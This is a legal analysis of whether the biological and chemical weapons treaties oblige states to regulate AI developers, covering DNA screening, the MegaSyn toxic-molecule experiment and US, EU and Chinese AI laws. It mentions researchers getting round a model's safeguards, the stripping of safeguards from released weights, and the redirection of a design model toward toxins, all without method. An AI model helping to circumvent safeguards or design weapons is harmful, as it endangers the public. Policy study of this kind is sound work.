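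They reply that controls must distinguish peaceful from hostile uses, and that screening is a way to do this. An attacker is unlikely to announce a hostile purpose, so the supplier has to infer it from the order and who placed it. Most orders raise no concern. A small share get a closer look, which usually turns up a legitimate reason, and the supplier fills the order. Without screening, a state would have to either let every order through, which would neglect Article IV, or restrict every order, which would violate Article X. State practice supports this reply, since governments already weigh the benefits of risky research against its dangers and add restrictions accordingly.

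The minimalist reading fails because a supplier cannot tell whether Article I applies without asking about the customer. The same DNA can have a peaceful justification in a vaccine laboratory and none in the hands of a group planning an attack. Article IV also requires prevention, and preventive checks, such as those at airports, always affect some innocent people.

The reply answers Iran less completely. The choice between unlimited access and a general restriction leaves out other options, such as licensing laboratories. Berman mentions licensing but thinks it would severely restrict the market. More importantly, screening separates peaceful from hostile users only if suppliers judge customers fairly. A cautious company may find it easier to refuse an unfamiliar university in a poor country than to check its credentials, and Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that companies sometimes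 have to decide for themselves whether an order is legitimate. Published criteria and a right to have refusals reviewed would make compulsory screening much easier to reconcile with Article X.

### What the precedent means for AI developers

AI developers can control access to their products much as DNA suppliers can. A company that runs its model on its own computers receives each request and can refuse it, and it can learn more about its customers than an inspector could. Both products are useful to many researchers and dangerous in the hands of a few people. A state could therefore borrow the tiered approach, with light checks on everyone and proof of identity and purpose for the most sensitive biological help. Alexanian and colleagues' answer to Article X would apply here too, because such checks would interfere little with most users.

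Leaders of AI companies have endorsed compulsory checks by DNA suppliers. FAI, a US think tank, helped to organise an open letter on the subject. Its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, together with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI executives would now find it awkward to argue that a general-purpose supplier should never have to check its customers, although their signatures do not commit them to the same rules for AI models.

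The main legal difference between DNA synthesis companies and AI developers is in what they supply. Synthetic DNA can be part of a biological agent, and many export lists already name it. An AI model supplies information and falls outside Article I, so a case for regulating AI developers has to rest on Article IV without the support that Article I gives to controls on DNA. Berman leaves AI models aside for a related reason, saying they raise "distinct regulatory challenges".

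Hostile requests are also harder for an AI developer to recognise than for a DNA supplier. A supplier can compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, although this is becoming less reliable because AI tools can design dangerous sequences that are not on any list. A developer has no such list for conversations. A question about how a virus spreads may come from a student, a nurse or an attacker, and an attacker can divide a project into questions that each look harmless. A state could reasonably expect a developer to catch fewer attackers than a DNA supplier does, and to rely more on testing what the model can do before anyone uses it.

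The comparison works least well for models whose weights a company has released. The nearest equivalent in biology is the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The new American policy requires these machines to run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall pointed out that the rule applies only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not compel them. A manufacturer might still trace and replace an old synthesiser, but nobody can do that with released weights, and a user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Any check that Article IV requires would therefore have to come before release.

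DNA screening also affects how necessary AI rules are. Mehta and Hopkins describe synthesis as the key point at which to intercept misuse, because that is where a digital design becomes physical material. A government with universal screening could reasonably argue that it does not need to regulate AI models, but none of the four jurisdictions in the table has universal screening yet. Even universal screening would not stop someone from cultivating a natural pathogen with a model's help, as Aum tried to do without one, and it would not protect against nerve agents, which contain no DNA.

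## The MegaSyn experiment: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a private AI model

In 2021, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, ran the best-known test of how someone might misuse a private AI model to find new chemical weapons. Their model, MegaSyn, proposes molecules that might become medicines. The scientists set it to look for toxic molecules instead, and in under six hours it listed about 40,000 that it predicted would be highly toxic. The test was lawful and hurt nobody. It is a useful case because it took place entirely on one company's computer and left no chemicals for an inspector to find.

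### What the company did and did not show

The scientists ran the test for a conference on how new science may affect the weapons treaties, held by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described it in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* but did not publish the list, which included known warfare agents and many new molecules. They wrote that misuse had not occurred to them before the invitation, although predicting toxicity was part of their work.

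The results were only predictions, since the company did not make or test any of the molecules or examine whether anyone could make them. Some of the predictions may be wrong, and a poison that nobody can produce or store is useless as a weapon. The OPCW's working group on AI cites the study as evidence that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to find dangerous chemicals. That is a fair conclusion from the test, and more cautious than one based on the figure of 40,000 alone.

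MegaSyn was a specialised tool, whereas the working group describes newer AI agents that coordinate several stages of design and evaluation with little guidance. The experiment still matters in law, mainly because a government could not easily claim after March 2022 that nobody had thought of the problem.

### Whether a list of molecules is a weapon

Article I of the CWC bans developing chemical weapons as well as producing them, so a breach can occur before anyone makes a chemical. The treaty does not define "develop". Designing a poison on a computer is arguably the first step in developing it. Against that, Article II defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals, munitions or equipment, and a predicted molecule is none of these. This objection is the stronger argument when the designer has only a list of predicted molecules. It weakens once the designer has chosen a candidate, worked out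 how to make it and started looking for ingredients, because those steps are hard to describe as anything but development.

The company behind MegaSyn had a permitted purpose, so the case doesn't depend on whether a list of toxic molecules can itself be a chemical weapon. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as research or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The company wanted to warn people about a danger and had no chemicals, so neither it nor the United States broke Article I. If a group like Aum Shinrikyo had run the same search to choose a weapon, its purpose would not have been permitted, and a prosecutor could have charged its members with attempt or conspiracy without proving that the list was itself a weapon.

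### What the United States had to prohibit

In October 1998, about 18 months after the treaty took effect, Congress passed the criminal statute that Article VII(1)(a) requires. Section 229 of the federal criminal code bans developing, producing, possessing or using a chemical weapon. Its definition of a chemical weapon follows the treaty's, so it covers molecules devised after 1998.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 229 did not apply to a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob, because Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover purely local crimes that the states already punish. Even under this narrow reading, the statute would very likely cover a plot to make a new warfare agent.

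As the treaty requires, Section 229 also bans assisting anyone "in any way" to violate it. An AI developer that knew a customer was planning an attack and kept serving him would be assisting him, even if it supplied only information. A careless developer is harder to convict, because assisting someone normally requires knowing something of what that person is doing. A company that sells a powerful design tool without asking how it will be used has probably not committed this offence. If the state has a duty to deal with such carelessness, it must come from another provision.

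The other two parts of Article VII(1) added little in this case. Part (b) only forbids a state to "permit" banned activities in places under its control. A state can hardly permit something it has no reason to suspect, so this duty is close to the rule in *Corfu Channel*. Part (b) would matter if American officials learned that a contractor at an overseas base was using a model to design a weapon. Section 229 applies to Americans abroad, as part (c) requires, so it would cover an American chemist who ran such a model in another country.

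### The national authority

Article VII(4) requires each party to designate or set up a National Authority as "the national focal point for effective liaison" with the OPCW and other parties. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 192 of the 193 parties have done so. In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority, and the Commerce Department collects declarations from industry.

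Article VII(4) requires a point of contact but does not specify its powers, staff or scientific knowledge. A small office that answers the OPCW's letters could meet this requirement. Urbina and colleagues suggested a hotline for reporting misuse of AI tools to the authorities, and a National Authority would be an obvious host. But Article VII(4) begins with the words "In order to fulfil its obligations", so the office's work depends on the state's other duties. If a state must supervise AI design tools, it needs a public body able to do so, but Article VII(4) alone does not create a duty to supervise them.

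### Why "ensure" may ask more than "prohibit"

Article VI(2) is the more promising source because it requires states to "ensure" that people deal with toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. A state can prohibit conduct with a criminal statute alone, but to ensure compliance it must also find out what people are doing and act on violations. The ITLOS opinion on seabed mining supports this reading.

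The second sentence of Article VI(2) begins "To this end" and requires states to open scheduled chemicals and certain plants to verification. This reads more naturally as one means among several of meeting the duty to "ensure" in the first sentence. A government could argue that verification is the whole duty, so a state that files its declarations and admits inspectors has done enough. But the first sentence covers every toxic chemical, and on that reading it would do nothing about a new poison on no schedule, which is the kind MegaSyn listed.

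Article VI(2) concerns chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them). A model is neither, so the article gives states no duty to control software for its own sake. But the article also covers developing toxic chemicals, and a design model is a tool for doing that. The measures a state needs may therefore include rules about tools, as under BWC Article IV.

Whether they do depends partly on how well controls on chemicals work without them. The OPCW's working group says that people trying to make such weapons have historically been held back because they need ingredients, specialised equipment, supply chains and long practical experience. It says AI planning tools can now replace some of the experience. The other obstacles are physical, and existing controls apply to them. A government could therefore argue that it doesn't need to regulate the models if it monitors the chemicals.

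That argument was good in 2021, but it has since been weakened by cloud laboratories, automated facilities that run experiments for customers elsewhere. The working group notes that a customer who combines such a service with AI design tools need not handle ingredients or equipment, so monitoring purchases reveals only some of the relevant activity. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. These facilities keep chemicals on site, so Article VI(2) applies to them more directly than to a software company. A state could reasonably start by requiring them to check customers and orders, much as DNA suppliers do.

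The United States probably did not breach Article VI(2) in 2021 by having no rule on drug-design models. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had included a section on AI in its 2018 report, but only as a subject to keep assessing, and even the scientists who used MegaSyn had not thought of misuse. After the results appeared, due diligence probably required at least an inquiry into who offered such tools, what they could do and whether any safeguards worked. This would have cost little. How much regulation should follow depends on the findings of such an inquiry, and the MegaSyn test alone is not enough evidence to justify a licensing system.

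### How the usual machinery misses a software company

The CWC's routine supervision depends on quantities. States declare plants that make or use scheduled chemicals above certain amounts. They also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of many unscheduled organic chemicals, because those plants could switch to making weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had nothing to declare from the test because it had made no chemicals, and an inspector would have found only a list on a computer. The United States could have filed complete and accurate declarations that year without knowing about the test.

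Revising the schedules would not solve this, because the parties first changed them in 2019, 22 years after the treaty entered into force, whereas MegaSyn produced its list within hours. Another state can ask for clarification or request a challenge inspection, but it needs some reason for suspicion.

The ban covers far more than the routine checks do, because it is not limited to the chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules. The treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Anyone who made one of the 40,000 molecules to attack people would therefore have made a chemical weapon, but the routine checks might not detect it.

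The working group reached a similar view from the scientific side. It expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly in how people use design software, for example in unusual patterns of requests. Normally, only the company that runs the software has records of this use. A government that wants to see them needs either the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand them, and the CWC's declaration system provides neither.

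### How many states have a law

By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported laws implementing the CWC, according to the OPCW.

| Legislation reported | States parties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all the "initial measures" | 130 | 67% |
| Covers some of them | 36 | 19% |
| None adopted, or nothing reported | 27 | 14% |

The figures rely on what governments report about themselves. Only nine of the 27 states in the last row answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025, so some of them may have laws that the OPCW has not heard of. Others may have overstated what they have done.

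The parties agreed on the list of "initial measures" in 2013 to judge each other's progress. It includes legal definitions, controls on toxic chemicals, criminal penalties, rules for nationals abroad, a power to make regulations and a National Authority. States with declarable plants need additional measures. Nothing on the list concerns software, so a state can be among the 130 without knowing whether any company on its territory offers a model like MegaSyn.

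The 2013 list is a monitoring tool, and the OPCW describes it as the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no declarable plants. It is good evidence of what every state must have. A government might argue that the list also settles what "necessary measures" means, since the parties agreed on it, but it is poor evidence that a country with a large AI industry needs nothing more. The item on regulations also helps such a country, because a government that can already make rules under its CWC statute may be able to cover design tools without a new act of parliament.

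### What the OPCW's experts recommended

The OPCW's working group mainly recommended persuasion. It advised the organisation to build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals, partly to teach developers about the CWC and how people could misuse their products. It also wanted the OPCW to contact companies that offer AI tools for chemical synthesis and encourage them to adopt "active governance approaches".

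The working group said that under such self-regulation, a company could verify who its users are and, where appropriate, what they want the tool for. It could also block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The group took these ideas largely from work on biological models and thought they might suit chemistry too. As with other AI models, these measures work best when the company runs the tool itself, but some design tools are open source.

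The group recommended that the OPCW run a programme to teach government officials what AI can currently do, how to recognise misuse and how to use AI safely in chemistry. It also recommended a "twinning" scheme to pair states that have advanced AI skills with states that have fewer. The twinning scheme is the only recommendation addressed to states parties, and it is also addressed to the OPCW's secretariat.

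The group did not mention a legal duty to regulate AI developers in its recommendations, but this is weak evidence that no such duty exists, because nobody had asked it for a legal opinion. Its members came from the Scientific Advisory Board, universities and the technology and chemical industries, and its questions were about technical abilities, warning signs and existing safeguards. The group observed that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. If so, supervising developers falls to states.

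The group also suggested that the OPCW could contribute to certification standards for preventing the misuse of AI in chemistry, which may prove to be its most legally important idea. Such a standard would be voluntary at first, but under the ICJ's climate opinion some non-binding standards are relevant to due diligence. Once a workable standard existed, a government with developers on its territory would have to justify ignoring it.

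### How governments have responded

The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, discussed new technologies in March 2026. Its *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records a secretariat briefing and statements by 18 delegations, including the United States and China, but no decision on the subject.

*Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany* (Korczynski, 2026) welcomed the group's final report and the creation of a post for an AI adviser. *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) welcomed the work on both risks and opportunities. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* welcomed the board's recommendations on emerging technologies.

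India (2026) was more reserved. It took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations among the parties on how to carry them out, with attention to cost and the effect on the secretariat's priorities. It also promoted the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary framework from a summit it had hosted the month before, as a way for all states to strengthen their national implementation of the CWC. The framework aims to lower barriers to adopting AI. Shared tools could help a National Authority with few staff, but making AI easier to obtain may conflict with identity checks on the most sensitive chemistry tools.

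These responses do not amount to an agreement on what Articles VI and VII require. A state can welcome an expert report without accepting a legal duty, and both Germany and India paid much attention to how the OPCW might use AI in its own work. But the United States and the European Union helped fund the working group, and China hosted one of its meetings, so all three would find it especially hard to deny knowing of the risk.

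### A state with no law and a state with a general ban

Suppose two states each host a company with a model like MegaSyn. One state has no CWC legislation, and the other has a general criminal ban on chemical weapons but no rules for AI tools.

| Question | No CWC law | General criminal ban only |
|---|---|---|
| Has the state met Article VII(1)(a)? | No, whether or not anyone misuses a model | Yes, if the ban covers all toxic chemicals and applies to companies |
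| Could it prosecute a customer who designs a poison for an attack? | Only for another crime, such as planning a murder | Yes, with proof of a hostile purpose and enough progress towards a weapon |
| Would it hear about the design work? | Probably not | Probably not, unless the company or an informant reports it |
| Has it met Article VI(2)? | No | Doubtful, if it has never examined the risk |

The state with no law is in the same position as Japan before April 1995. It is also less able to help other countries, because most extradition treaties cover only conduct that is a crime in both states, so a suspect there might be safe from foreign prosecution. The state's breach has nothing to do with AI, and it could fix much of the problem by enacting an ordinary statute.

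The second state should check the wording of its ban, because a law that punishes only people who make scheduled chemicals may not cover a new molecule from a model. The OPCW reports that some states cannot fit all the treaty's definitions into their laws, sometimes because the offence is part of a general penal code. It also reports that some codes solve this problem by referring to the definitions in the treaties. Such a reference would also cover new poisons.

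If its ban is well drafted, the second state has a respectable defence. It has met the CWC's most specific requirement, and neither the OPCW nor the parties have told it to regulate AI developers. But Article VI(2) requires more than a prohibition, and since 2022 governments have had good reason to ask what these models can do. If the state has never inquired, another party could plausibly argue that it has not taken the necessary measures to "ensure" compliance. That argument is much weaker if the state has investigated and found that its controls on chemicals and laboratories are enough.

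A state that decides to regulate must also choose which companies to cover. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was a small firm that ran a specialised model on its own server. A law that applied only to the largest AI developers, or only to models that needed enormous computing power to train, would not have covered it.

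## American frontier AI laws measured against the treaties

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the makers of the largest general-purpose AI models. None of these laws would have applied to MegaSyn. The three laws and the federal criminal statutes that implement the BWC and the CWC make up most of the American law on how AI might contribute to biological and chemical weapons. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, so its law is the best test of whether a state party does what the treaties require.

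### The federal crimes

Congress implemented the BWC with the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which became law in May 1990, 15 years after the United States joined the treaty. Its main provision, section 175 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison, including for attempts and conspiracies. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence of possessing a type or quantity of agent that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, which prosecutors can charge without proving a plan to attack anyone. Section 229 is the equivalent ban on chemical weapons.

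Section 842(p) of the same code bans teaching someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to help a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one. It gives prosecutors a second charge against an AI company that knowingly helps a plotter, but like section 229 it probably does not cover a company that is only careless.

A laboratory must register with the federal health or agriculture department before it holds any pathogen or toxin on a federal list, and its staff must pass security checks. Federal law has no comparable system for AI models.

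### Three nearly identical state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its full text is in *California SB 53* (2025), from Georgetown University's AGORA archive of AI legislation. New York's governor signed the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

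MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements in the three laws as nearly identical. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

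All three laws address weapons through the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One listed way a model could do this is by giving someone expert-level help in making or releasing a biological, chemical or other weapon of mass destruction. The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form, which fits the treaties because they require only "necessary" measures.

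| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
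| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California and Illinois also protect employees who report a serious danger, which gives officials another source of information. Auditors in Illinois must be financially independent of the developer and may see unredacted documents. They check whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, but do not have to judge whether its models are safe.

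### Disclosure and prevention

A large developer must follow its own framework, which describes how it tests for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model. None of the three laws limits how dangerous a model may be or specifies a safeguard. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California does not require developers to mitigate catastrophic risk "in any way".

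By definition, a framework must contain protocols to mitigate catastrophic risks, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. However, the company decides how strong those protocols are, and it can weaken them later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Legislators considered stronger wording. A 2025 text of the New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act contains no such duty. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

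The rule on incidents fits BWC Article IV badly. The three laws treat misuse of a model for a weapon as a reportable "critical safety incident" only once harm results. Suppose a customer uses a model to obtain a pathogen for an attack, and the company discovers this and closes the account. The laws do not require a report because nobody has been hurt, although the customer has already acquired what Article I of the BWC bans. The company might well call the police anyway, but the laws leave that decision to the company even though the police could do the most good at this stage.

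The 50-casualty threshold is a smaller problem. The treaties have no such threshold, and Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to kill the leader of a rival movement would have fallen below it. But a model able to help with a large attack could usually help with a small one, so developers who test for large attacks should also learn much about the risk of small ones.

Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a model, which could give officials some warning. But none of the three laws expressly lets an official delay a release or order better safeguards. New York's office comes closest to being a regulator, because it can make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements.

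### Whether voluntary safeguards count

Most of the protection against misuse comes from measures that developers adopted voluntarily, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. BWC Article IV requires each state party to "take" measures, and a company's filter is not a measure that the state has taken. Fewer additional rules are "necessary" if the filters work well, but a government can rely on this only if it has checked that they do.

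A voluntary safeguard becomes part of the state's own measures once the law enforces it. California enforces such safeguards by fining companies that break their own frameworks. This is the best answer to the claim that American safeguards are merely promises, but it is incomplete because a company can rewrite its framework.

The California legislature found that the major developers had made voluntary frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) advises governments to consider mandates where competition between companies keeps the whole industry from adopting good practice.

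The threat of lawsuits might also make companies more careful, and a state could cite its courts as one of its measures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* explains why that threat is unreliable for biological risks. One company may supply the model, another the biological material, and a third may run the experiment, so it is hard to decide who should have prevented the harm. An outbreak can also spread to countries where none of them operates. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law gives private people a right to sue over a violation.

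### Developers outside the laws

Frontier developers that earn less than $500 million a year must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but they need not publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. The civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers, so the law does little to enforce the duties of smaller ones. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

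The laws' failure to cover specialised models is a more serious gap. All three laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for a wide range of tasks. A biological design tool trained on genetic data meets neither condition, and such tools generally need far less computing power than the threshold. MegaSyn would have been exempt on both grounds. New York, unlike California, also exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research on AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Universities develop many biological models, so this exemption would matter if New York extended its act to such models.

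Releasing a model's weights counts as deployment, so a large developer must publish its risk assessment by the time it releases them. It may then release the weights whatever the assessment shows, unless its own framework forbids this. Someone who downloads the model and strips out its safeguards is probably not a frontier developer, because they have not used the computing power that the definition requires. BWC Article IV covers anyone in the United States who tries to develop a biological weapon, whether or not they are a frontier developer, including with a modified model or one from abroad.

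The INHR proposals would fill much of this gap. A working group of experts from several countries, including China and the United States, prepared them after discussions at places such as the BWC meetings in Geneva. Fourteen organisations endorsed them, among them institutions in China, India, Russia and the United States. INHR recommends that governments:

- set standards for testing general-purpose and biological models before release;
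- consider a biosecurity assessment before anyone starts to build a biological model;
- consider limits on open access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data;
- develop their own capacity to probe models for dangerous abilities;
- name one national body as the technical contact on these risks.

These proposals are cautious, and most let a government decide against a rule. They are a useful benchmark because experts from rival powers could agree on them. No American law requires the second or third, and each company chooses what form the first takes.

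### Federal policy and the attempts to override state law

The federal government has preferred voluntary cooperation. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

The same month, Mills reports, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. This shows that the government can act quickly against a single company. But export controls address transfers abroad, so they are mainly relevant to Article III of the BWC and would do little about an American customer who uses the model at home.

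Washington has also tried to stop the states from regulating. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the more important proposals are in Congress:

- In June 2026 two members of the House released a draft that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that it did too little.
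- In July members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it is meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules.
- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. It too would override state laws.

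SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If Congress overrode the state laws, the effect on treaty compliance would depend on what replaced them. The Senate draft would bring the United States closer to complying with BWC Article IV than it is now, because officials could prevent a release. Replacing the state laws with weaker federal duties, or with none, would remove existing measures at a time when the government knows more about the danger. That would be very hard to reconcile with due diligence, which requires a state to keep its measures up to date.

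### Why federalism is no excuse

Under international law, the United States cannot defend itself against a foreign government's complaint about a dangerous model by saying that the matter belongs to California. Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility treats the acts of a state's organs as the state's own, whether they belong to the central government or to a territorial unit. Some treaties contain a clause that reduces the duties of federal countries, but neither the BWC nor the CWC has one.

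The ICJ applied this principle to the United States in 1999, when Arizona was about to execute a German citizen named Walter LaGrand. The Court ordered the United States to do what it could to delay the execution and said that the governor of Arizona had to comply with the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day. In 2001 the Court held that the United States had breached the order.

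The rule also helps the United States. SB 53 counts as an American measure under BWC Article IV even though Congress had no part in it, and state inspectors count as much as federal ones. Only three states have such laws, but this matters little because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 may also apply beyond California's borders because it is not expressly limited to developers based there.

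### What the US Constitution limits

The phrase "constitutional processes" lets the United States divide the work of implementing the treaties between Congress and the states, but the country must still ensure that the work is done. When the Senate approved the CWC in 1997, it attached a condition that nothing in the treaty requires legislation that the US Constitution prohibits. The condition binds the president domestically, but CWC Article XXII prohibits reservations to the treaty's articles, so other parties need not accept the condition as a limit on US obligations to them.

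In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read section 229 narrowly because Congress had not clearly stated that it meant the law to reach further. The decision is only a limited obstacle to new federal legislation. The justices left standing *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which allows Congress to implement a valid treaty even on subjects it could not otherwise regulate. Congress hardly needs that power here, because selling AI models across the country is interstate commerce. After *Bond*, however, a new statute should state clearly which developers and models it covers. Congress also cannot order state legislatures to regulate for it, so a national rule would require either federal enforcement or incentives for states to cooperate.

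Free speech is a more serious limit. American appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer code to some degree, but in a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, one of them allowed the government to restrict what the code does. Nobody yet knows how the Supreme Court would classify a model's weights or its answers. A ban on publishing weights would certainly face a challenge. Some reporting duties might too, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content.

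Safety rules for AI developers are easier to defend than either of those. Test results are more factual than a company's opinion of what counts as hate speech, and protecting people from biological weapons is as strong a public interest as a government can claim. In 1997 another appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher of a manual for contract killers, where the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals. A rule requiring tests and access controls for the most dangerous models therefore has a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

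### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws on prevention. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and mitigate its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

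Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws because all of them make developers assess and disclose risks. The grouping is accurate, but the differences matter more for the treaties. In the EU, the duty to mitigate comes from legislation rather than from a document the company wrote, and a regulator can order a dangerous model off the market. Like the state laws, however, the AI Act leaves out most biological design tools, because its rules for models cover only general-purpose ones.

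China regulates AI mainly through the services that companies offer. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make providers of public services responsible for illegal content and require many of them to pass a security assessment. The measures do not cover models that a company or institute develops without offering them to the public in China. A national safety framework of September 2025 includes the risk that AI could spread knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance. The Biosecurity Law of 2021 bans biological weapons. China can therefore tightly control a public chatbot, but its binding AI rules contain little that specifically addresses help with weapons.

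### No government has linked its AI law to the treaties

Congress stated that one purpose of the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act was to implement the BWC. The 1998 statute on chemical weapons has the CWC in its title. By contrast, the AI provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws mention neither treaty, and no government appears to have described an AI law as implementing either one.

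California passed SB 53 out of concern for public safety, and its legislature expressed no view on Article IV. This weakens the argument that the treaties already require such laws, because state practice supports a reading of a treaty only if it reflects the parties' agreement. Copying SB 53 would not by itself show that other countries felt bound to do so. INHR does not claim that they are bound. It recommends measures for governments to consider, and experts' recommendations are not state practice.

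The laws' silence about the treaties does not count against the United States if it is accused of a breach, because a law can satisfy a treaty whatever the legislature's reasons for passing it. A government that wanted to strengthen the duty could do so with very little effort by listing its AI law in the information on national legislation that parties to the BWC already exchange each year. That would be the first clear evidence that a state regards such a law as part of its treaty obligations.

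### Whether American law is enough

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it prohibit biological and chemical weapons? | Yes | Federal crimes cover development, possession and knowing assistance |
| Does it require prevention? | In part | Large developers must follow safeguards, but they choose the safeguards |
| Does it supervise and enforce? | In part | States receive reports and can seek fines, and Illinois adds audits in 2028, but no AI law lets officials stop a release |
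| Does it reach the developers that matter? | In part | It covers the largest companies and misses specialised models |

A lawyer defending the United States would begin with the discretion the treaties leave to each state. No agreed interpretation of BWC Article IV or CWC Article VI mentions AI developers. The federal government punishes biological and chemical weapons offences severely and supervises the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The largest AI developers also have enforceable duties, which most state parties have not imposed. An obligation of conduct requires reasonable efforts, and it is reasonable to gather evidence through disclosure before imposing stricter rules on a useful technology. A tribunal that looked only for a "manifest" failure, as the ICJ did in the Srebrenica case, would probably accept this defence.

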